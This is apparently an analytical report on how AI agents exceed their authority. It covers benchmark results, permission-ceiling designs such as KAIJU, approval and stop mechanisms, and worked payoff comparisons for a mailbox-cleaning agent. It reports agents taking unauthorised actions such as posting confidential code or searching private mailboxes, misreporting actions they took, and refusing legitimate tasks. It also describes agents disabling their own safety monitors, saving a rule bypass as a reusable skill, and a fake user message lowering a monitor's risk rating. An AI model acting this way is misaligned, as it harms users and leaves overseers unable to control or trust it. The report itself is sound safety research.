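An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first version and holds back in the second. Always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random can't score above 25%. On average, the 17 models passed 46% of pairs, and were right 81% of the time when they should have acted and 59% when they should have held back. They passed only 39% of the pairs in which the change made the requested action ambiguous. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in 91% of the tasks it should have done and held back in 65% of those it shouldn't, while Opus's rates were 77% and 79%.

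More capable models may not solve this without specific training. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than their predecessors, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting and worse at holding back. The models refused or asked about as often in tasks that involved changing data (63%) as in those that involved only reporting it (62%). The threshold formula recommends more caution when changing data, since a wrong deletion usually does more harm than a wrong report.

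In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the work, a tool had already returned that reason to the agent, so missing information was not the main problem either. In one task, seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent took the action and then told the user that it had not. A designer who relied on the agent's report would count those runs as successes.

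### Wanting a result and allowing an action

All these tests concern agents that don't know what the user wants or can't deliver it properly. An agent that knows exactly what the user wants can still exceed its permissions, because people don't allow every way of getting a result they want. Zhang and colleagues, who described Emily's inbox, give the example of a programmer who asks an agent to find the cause of an error and consult an online forum. The agent posts some of the programmer's confidential code in a reply on the forum, then reports the correct fix. The programmer wanted the fix but never allowed the agent to post from their account.

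Wanting and allowing can come apart in either direction:

| | The user has allowed the deletion | The user has not allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants the message gone | The agent clears out a promotion when told to delete newsletters | Emily's agent deletes a promotion when told to suggest deletions |
| The user wants to keep the message | The agent deletes a school bulletin when told to delete all newsletters | The agent deletes a tax record when told to delete newsletters |

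The evidence for what a user wants also differs from the evidence for what she has allowed. An agent can learn what Emily wants from the messages she opens, keeps and deletes. To know what she has allowed, it needs to know what she said and what authority she has to give. A year of watching her delete promotions could make it almost certain that she wants them deleted, but would give it no evidence about whether she has allowed it to delete them.

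Sometimes the request contains no evidence about authority. In one pair of scenarios from *SudoBench*, a user tells the agent to carry out the action items in a memo, one of which is to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The user's wish and the memo's text are the same in both scenarios, but a verified colleague wrote the memo in one and an unverified outsider wrote it in the other. The agent should send the list only when the memo's author is verified. Even if software had blocked every unauthorised action, models with full information about sources and permissions would have got only 63% of the benchmark's pairs right, because they failed to carry out many authorised actions. When they gave a reason, they most often said the material was sensitive, which does not determine whether the user had authority over it.

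### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang and colleagues measured this with AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. Each task has a written contract that lists the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and the specific actions that would go beyond what the user authorised. In the programming example, the unauthorised action is posting on the forum. The tasks cover ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare.

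The simulated software doesn't block the unauthorised action, and the agent can always finish the job without it. Each task also puts some pressure on the agent, such as an instruction that is vague about where to stop, an old instruction that still seems to apply, or a colleague's suggestion to do something extra. In some tasks, the agent has to read so much that it may lose track of an early detail about its limits, much as Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to confirm. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any unauthorised action it proposes, but doesn't volunteer the limits.

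GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 each attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model compared each run with the contract. A person checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 97 on unauthorised actions and all 100 on whether the agent had finished the job.

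Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. It was about the same, 19.1%, among runs in which the agent completed the task, so a test that checked only task success would have passed 1,209 runs that included an unauthorised action.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But two of the models had statistically significant changes in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning may help an agent notice a limit or find a justification for crossing one, but the experiment doesn't show which happened.

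In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents took the unauthorised action in 17.9% of runs when it would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, ordinary pressures led to more unauthorised actions than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% versus 17.6%), so defending only against attackers would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Zhang and colleagues say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. That goes beyond their evidence, because they built the tasks from known failures, and everyday work may contain fewer pressures to overstep. But they counted only the unauthorised actions listed in each contract, so they may have missed others. Their runs also lasted only about five minutes, and a longer job would give an agent more opportunities to overstep.

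### Whether asking first helps

Agents consulted the user before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of these runs and in 21.6% of the others. The agents chose when to ask, so other differences between the runs may explain some or all of this gap.

Suppose half the tasks contain a clear hint about the user's limits. Agents ask the user a question in 60% of these tasks and overstep in 10%, whether or not they ask. In the other half, they ask in 10% and overstep in 25%, whether or not they ask. Agents would then overstep in about 12% of the runs where they asked and 20% of the runs where they didn't, even though asking had no effect.

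After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in runs where the agent had consulted the user. The adjustment rules out some explanations, such as one careful model asking more questions than the rest, but differences between individual tasks within the same area could still account for the result.

In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, the agent asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action. That was too late to prevent the action, although it might have prevented a second one. Some of these runs still count as having consulted the user because the agent asked before it finished the job, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking before acting.

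The simulated user also never got tired or approved something by mistake. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so even if asking helps, it might prevent fewer unauthorised actions with real users. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly require some agents to ask before acting and let others decide whether to ask, then test both groups on the same tasks with real users. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real people before anyone treats the difference as a benefit of asking.

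### Tasks built to tempt

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents do when exceeding their permissions would be useful. Its Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that the agent shouldn't take. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the necessary contact details. An agent that drifts beyond its authorization also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Nobody tells it to search them, but the tools return details that make further searching seem like a natural next step.

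Six of the 13 models completed at least 90% of the tasks, and they drifted in 43% to 61% of their runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, completed 92% of the tasks and drifted in 57% of its runs. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3% of its runs, but it completed 27% of the tasks, and an agent that gets little done has few chances to overstep. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model drifted less than several smaller ones.

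Cao and colleagues describe their set of tasks as a stress test, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. The researchers kept a task automatically only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, and revised the others or sent them to a person for review. The limits also come partly from unwritten professional norms, which agents might reasonably interpret differently. The studies of permission checkers found a similar problem when requests left limits unstated.

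Most of the drift was avoidable, however. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run by one of eight models did the job without overstepping. A person who reviewed 20 tasks judged that only 14 could be completed within the rules, so some tasks may have been impossible to complete without overstepping.

Collecting too much information was the most common kind of drift for almost every model, and it usually happened in the first half of a run. A mailbox agent might read the user's tax folder while looking for newsletters, long before it deletes anything. A confidence gate at the deletion step would come too late to protect the user's privacy.

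Running a task several times and checking whether the results agree wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either. On tasks where the three models that drifted most overstepped at least once in four attempts, they did so in about 85% of attempts on average. Separating planning from execution reduced one Qwen model's drift from 61% to 8%, but the share of its compliant runs that succeeded fell from 94% to 23%.

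Agents have also overstepped outside benchmarks. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company hadn't determined whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

### Confidence and overstepping in the same runs

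None of these studies measures both an agent's confidence about the user's intent and its unauthorised actions in the same runs. Matsnev recorded how uncertain agents were about the request, but not whether they exceeded their authority. Zhang et al. and Cao et al. recorded unauthorised actions, but didn't ask the agents how sure they were that the user wanted or had allowed those actions.

Without both measurements, a designer can't tell how a confidence gate would affect overstepping. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 190 of them unauthorised, and the gate allows the 500 in which the agent is most confident. If the agent is usually less confident about unauthorised actions, perhaps only 20 of them get through. If its confidence is unrelated to whether an action is authorised, about 95 get through. The number could be higher if agents overstep mainly when they are sure the user will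 be pleased. The AuthorizationBench results are compatible with all three possibilities.

The closest evidence comes from Codex's permission checker, which gave most out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating once the request stated the scope. But the checker was separate from the agent and was given the limits, so its ratings don't show whether an agent can judge its own authority from an ordinary request. A test of that would need to have the agent estimate separately, before each action, whether the user wants the result and whether they have allowed the action, and then record what the agent did.

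## Writing a permission rule and testing it

Nobody has yet measured whether an agent's confidence about the user's wishes predicts when it will overstep, so a permission rule should work even if confidence predicts nothing. Whoever writes the rule has to decide the most the agent may ever do, what it may do for the current task, which of those actions it must ask about first, and how the user can stop it or take back a permission.

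### The most the agent may ever do

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a system in which a language model plans the work and an ordinary program decides whether each step may run. The program makes four checks, and a different party outside the model controls each one:

| Check | Who controls it | In the mailbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: which tools the agent may use | The operator's policy | Mail tools but no payment tools |
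| Intent: the highest impact allowed for this task | Whoever starts the task | Level 1 |
| Impact: how much the action can change | The tool's author | Reading is 0, archiving 1, deleting 2 |
| Clearance: whether the agent may touch this object | An outside service | No access to the tax folder |

An action runs only if it passes all four, and if the outside service doesn't respond, the action doesn't run. "Intent" here means a level of authority, not what the user wants. A routine scheduled job gets level 0, a person starting a task gets level 1, and an explicit override gets level 2. The model can't set the level, because it would then in effect be approving its own actions. An agent that is 99% sure what the user wants therefore has the same limit on its authority as one that is 50% sure. At level 1, the mailbox agent could archive newsletters but never delete them.

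A ceiling like this sometimes blocks what the user plainly wants. In one of Guerin and Guerin's examples, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary file, and the program blocks the deletion because the task started at level 1. That is the best argument for a more flexible ceiling, but the user can provide the flexibility. A user who has seen the agent archive the right newsletters for months has reason to start the next task at level 2, and the agent's own certainty adds little to that evidence.

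The ceiling also works only if the impact ratings are accurate. An author who rated deletion as 1 would let the agent delete mail on an ordinary request. Command-line tools can do almost anything, so KAIJU rates their commands by matching patterns, which may miss a harmful command written in an unusual way. Guerin and Guerin tested KAIJU's speed and task success but not how many harmful actions it stops.

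### What the agent should do when it reaches the ceiling

In KAIJU, the model learns only that a step failed, not that a rule blocked it. This makes it harder for a manipulated model to probe the rules. But KAIJU responds to a failed step by trying other settings or another tool, so it may try another way to do something the operator has forbidden. The new attempt has to pass the same checks, but it could succeed if those checks have a gap.

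Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models would require them to treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). A model that could finish a job only by breaking a rule should therefore leave it unfinished. To do that, it needs a signal that a rule is in the way. An error message could read "not permitted" without revealing how the check works. This would give up some of KAIJU's secrecy but help the agent recognize when to stop trying.

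*Trust Is Not a Score* gives an example of what can happen when a system rewards only results. An agent found an interface that bypassed its task environment's rules and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. It then saved the bypass as a reusable skill, which later rounds of automatic refinement made more effective. Counting the violation as a failure would have removed the reason to keep the skill.

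Microsoft's draft code of conduct is a plan for training models, not an enforced limit. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, so there are no results yet. A designer would still need a limit on permissions that holds when the model ignores its training.

### What the agent may do for this task

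Below the ceiling, the agent needs a grant for this particular clean-up, ideally one that names the chosen messages, as IntentCap's leases do. But the user may not know at the start what the job will require. Babu (2026), in *AgentBetta*, describes an agent that starts with a small set of tools, permissions and other resources and adjusts them as it works:

1. The agent attempts the task, and a separate check returns pass, fail or undecided.
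2. If the result isn't a pass, the system looks for the missing resource and expands only that. A mailbox agent that overlooked receipts because it could see only subject lines would get the full messages, but not the power to delete them.
3. If the agent lacks a permission, the system can draft the narrowest request that would solve the problem. Someone or something outside the agent has to approve it, and some operations remain forbidden whatever the agent requests.
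4. After a success, the system can look for surplus resources the way *Aletheia* does, by taking one away and running the task again.

The system expands a resource only if it is sufficiently confident that the agent failed for lack of it. This confidence is about why the agent failed, not what the user wants, and even high confidence can only lead to a request for a permission.

In Babu's tests, 56% of attempts to remove a resource left the result intact, so a successful run often had more than it needed. The figure covers context and tools as well as permissions, so it doesn't show how much surplus authority a mailbox agent would typically have. *AgentBetta* limits these experiments to simulations and other settings where the task can safely run again, so they shouldn't involve deleting real mail.

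An agent has to ask the user before widening its own permissions, even when it is confident about what the user wants. Each request interrupts the user, and most requests may be reasonable, but the user can avoid many interruptions by approving likely extensions in advance, such as reading the full text of anything in the promotions folder. If the agent needs access the user didn't foresee, it has to wait for approval, which usually does less harm than letting it read the tax folder by mistake.

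### Which actions need a question first

*Trust Is Not a Score* argues against combining everything known about an action into one number. It cites an example from a commercial evaluation tool's documentation, in which a message is quarantined if three weighted probabilities add up to at least 0.6. An 85% probability that the message asks for the reader's password adds only 0.38 to the total, so the message gets through if the other two probabilities are low. A permission rule that added up the agent's confidence, its record and the reversibility of the action could fail in the same way, because high confidence could make up for a missing approval.

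The paper instead proposes mandatory checks that each return pass, fail or unknown. The action goes ahead only if every check that applies returns a pass. For yes-or-no warning signs, the paper proves that a weighted total gives the same decisions as separate checks exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single warning then blocks the action, whatever the other results are. Adding up scores does no harm with a threshold that low, but the example in the documentation uses a higher one.

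Low confidence may reduce the agent's autonomy, but high confidence doesn't excuse it from any of these checks. Suppose the mailbox user decides that the agent must always ask before deleting messages but normally doesn't need to ask before archiving them. The agent should still ask before archiving the school bulletins if it is only 60% sure it should archive them, and it has to ask before deleting them even if it is 99% sure it should.

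A score that can waive a check also deserves distrust because the text an agent reads or writes may change it. *Trust Is Not a Score* reports on a research system that paused an agent's action whenever a monitoring model rated the action's risk at 3 out of 10 or more. When testers added a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs dropped below the threshold.

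But asking has drawbacks, which the threshold formula weighs against the stakes. KAIJU avoids them because the part of the system that carries out the plan cannot ask the user anything. In one test, a conventional agent found that an astronomy package was missing and asked whether it could install it. KAIJU finished the same job in 31.7 seconds by other means. Guerin and Guerin treat the question as a failure to finish, but it was also reasonable to ask before changing someone's computer. A system that never asks is suitable only if its ceiling already rules out everything the user would want to be asked about.

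A required question protects people only if the agent can't act without an answer or go beyond what was approved. *Trust Is Not a Score* requires the agent to wait or stop if no qualified reviewer is available in time, so silence never counts as approval. It also ties each approval to the version of the action and the information that the reviewer saw. If the user approves deleting 400 messages and 12 more arrive that fit the description, the agent has to ask again before deleting the longer list.

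### How the user stops the agent or takes a permission back

The agent's confidence should not affect whether it accepts a stop. A very confident agent has the least reason of its own to accept one, and the user may be stopping it because it is sure of the wrong thing. According to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, Microsoft's draft would forbid its models to resist correction or shutdown, or to hide their reasoning. Seeing that reasoning could help a user notice sooner that something is wrong.

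KAIJU lets an operator send a message during a job. Steps already running continue to the end, and the rest wait while a language model reads the message and decides whether to continue, finish early or make a new plan. This is a good way to redirect an agent, but it has two weaknesses as an emergency stop. The model could misread "stop", and a deletion of 400 messages that has already begun would run to completion.

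Letting an agent finish a step before it stops can prevent damage, since an agent cut off halfway through moving a folder could leave some messages in neither place. A designer can keep most of this benefit by making the steps small. If the agent deletes 20 messages at a time, a stop between steps leaves the mailbox in order, and if the stop arrives during a step, the agent deletes at most 20 more messages before halting.

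Stopping a run doesn't necessarily take away the agent's permissions. A helper program may still hold a copy of the grant, or the agent may start again the next day with the same access. The program that checks permissions should therefore look up the current grant before every action, and the user should be able to cancel the grant through that program without the agent's cooperation. A mistaken cancellation delays the agent's work, but the user can restore the grant.

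### Comparing the rules on the mailbox

Suppose the agent reports 99% confidence that the user wants the newsletters deleted. As before, a wanted deletion earns 10 and an unwanted one loses 20. Asking the user loses 1, and the user answers wrongly 5% of the time. Archiving gives the same benefit as deleting, but a mistake loses only 2 because the user can move the messages back.

| Rule | Agent is right 80% of the time | Agent is right 99% of the time |
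|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking when confidence is high | 4 | 9.7 |
| Always ask before deleting | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Archive without asking, never delete | 7.6 | 9.88 |

Which of the first two rules is better depends on whether the agent's confidence is accurate, and the user can't tell that from the 99%. If the agent might be either of these two, always asking is better when there is more than about a 35% chance that it is the one that is right 80% of the time. Archiving does best in both columns, so on these numbers the user doesn't have to know which agent they have.

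If a rule gave the agent less autonomy as its confidence rose, the agent would have to ask even at 99% confidence, so it would earn the same as if it always asked. It would earn less if the rule also let it delete without asking when it was less confident. For example, an agent that is 75% confident, and right 75% of the time, earns 2.5 by deleting and about 5.9 by asking.

If the agent is right in a fraction q of cases, deleting earns 30q − 20, asking earns 10.5q − 2 and archiving earns 12q − 2. Archiving therefore earns the most unless the agent is always wrong, when it ties with asking, or always right, when it ties with deleting.

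That result depends heavily on assuming that archiving is as good as deleting when the user wants the mail gone. If archiving is worth less than 8.5 of the 10 points, asking about deletion is better, however accurate the agent is. Someone who has run out of storage or wants private messages destroyed might well value archiving below that.

The loss of 2 also assumes that the user notices the mistake in time. If a parent misses a school deadline because the bulletin was in the archive, moving it back doesn't help. With a loss of 20, archiving would earn the same as deleting.

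The comparison also changes if the user is inattentive. If the user approved every wanted deletion but caught only 13.6% of unwanted ones, like Anthropic's testers, asking would earn 3.5 with the 80% agent, while deleting without asking would earn 4 and archiving would still earn 7.6.

### When no reversible substitute exists

Some actions have no reversible alternative like the archive folder. Suppose an agent has to pay a plumber by irreversible bank transfer. Paying the right account on time is worth 10, and paying the wrong one loses 1,000. An agent that is right 99% of the time averages −0.1 if it pays without asking and 7.9 if it asks, so it should still ask.

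If the agent is right only 80% of the time, paying without asking loses 192 on average. Asking still loses 3.4, because a user who wrongly approves 5% of the bad payments lets a bad one through in every hundred transfers. The user would do better to make the payment themselves.

A narrower permission can still help. If the bank enforces a spending limit that cuts the possible loss to 100, asking earns 5.6 with the less accurate agent and about 8.4 with the more accurate one. The limit reduces the damage from a mistake without making the payment any easier to reverse. The user could also restrict transfers to accounts they have paid before, which would prevent payments to a stranger but not a second payment of the same bill.

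### Tests to run before relying on a rule

A designer can run most of these tests on a copy of the mailbox, where mistakes do no harm.

1. **Ask someone else to write test cases.** In *Trust Is Not a Score*, the checks for a coding agent initially missed 7 of 87 violations that the author had constructed. After the author improved the checks, they missed none. Then another company's model, which knew the policy but not the checks themselves, wrote 124 new cases. The checks missed 16 of the 62 violations they should have been able to catch, such as passwords inside web addresses. A weighted score tuned to give the best results missed the same ones, since no way of combining checks can replace one that is missing.

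2. **Check the actions that confidence would let through.** At the mailbox payoffs, deleting alone beats asking only if the agent is right more than 92.3% of the time. If the agent proposes deletions while the user decides every case, 38 in a row without an error would make the designer 95% sure of this. An agent that is right 80% of the time would pass that test about once in 5,000 attempts, but one that is right 99% of the time would also fail about a third of the time. The 38 have to be separate decisions, because 400 deletions that rest on one reading of "old" are a single trial. The user's errors matter too. Someone who answers wrongly 5% of the time would seem to disagree with even the 99% agent in about 6% of cases, so the designer should ask again about every disagreement.

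3. **Take permissions away one at a time.** The designer can rerun the clean-up without access to the sent-mail folder, for example, and should repeat this on several different jobs.

4. **Change something after the user approves.** Adding a message to the list, or changing the user's instructions, should make the old approval lapse. *Trust Is Not a Score* tried this on 18 scripted sequences of events. The full rule gave the intended result in all 18, but a version that kept old approvals after such changes got only 13 right. The author wrote both the rule and the sequences, so the test shows what the extra requirement does, not how often real agents would need it.

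5. **Stop the agent from the device the user will have at hand.** Summer Yue couldn't stop hers from her phone. The designer should count the actions that take place after the stop, then cancel the grant and check that neither the agent nor any helper can still use it.

6. **Put a known mistake in a request for approval.** If a list of newsletters includes a tax receipt, a user who reads the list should object. Over 20 such lists, someone who catches 95% of mistakes would miss about one, and someone as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would miss about 17. The system must block the deletion of the receipt whatever the user answers.

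### Signs that a rule is failing

Errors among high-confidence actions are the most direct sign, and an overall success rate can hide them. Suppose an agent handles 950 easy cases correctly and makes 50 deletions without asking, 10 of them wrong. Its overall success rate is 99%, but 20% of those deletions are wrong. Checking a random sample of the deletions would reveal this. With the mailbox payoffs, the agent should go back to asking if more than 7.7% of them are unwanted.

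An agent's permissions can keep growing unnoticed because each addition has a good reason. Someone adds a permission when a job fails for lack of access, but nobody has an obvious reason to remove one after a job succeeds. If each new job starts with whatever worked last time, it inherits any permissions it doesn't need. *AgentBetta* can reuse a setup that worked before, but it checks the setup against current permissions, so an old grant can't restore access the user has withdrawn. If a log shows dozens of additions and no removals, probably nobody is testing whether the agent still needs its access.

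A user who approves everything may be careless, or may have an agent that is always right. How long they take to approve is more informative. If a user approves a list of 400 messages in two seconds, the same time they take for a list of four, they probably aren't reading either list. Adding questions would make this worse, so the designer should remove the least important ones.

Users reveal needless blocks when they do the blocked action by hand or turn the checks off. The improved checks in *Trust Is Not a Score* refused only 2 of 87 legitimate changes, but according to the paper, constructed cases can't show how much delay such refusals cause in practice. When the same block recurs, the principal should find out whether the user needs the action before widening the next grant.
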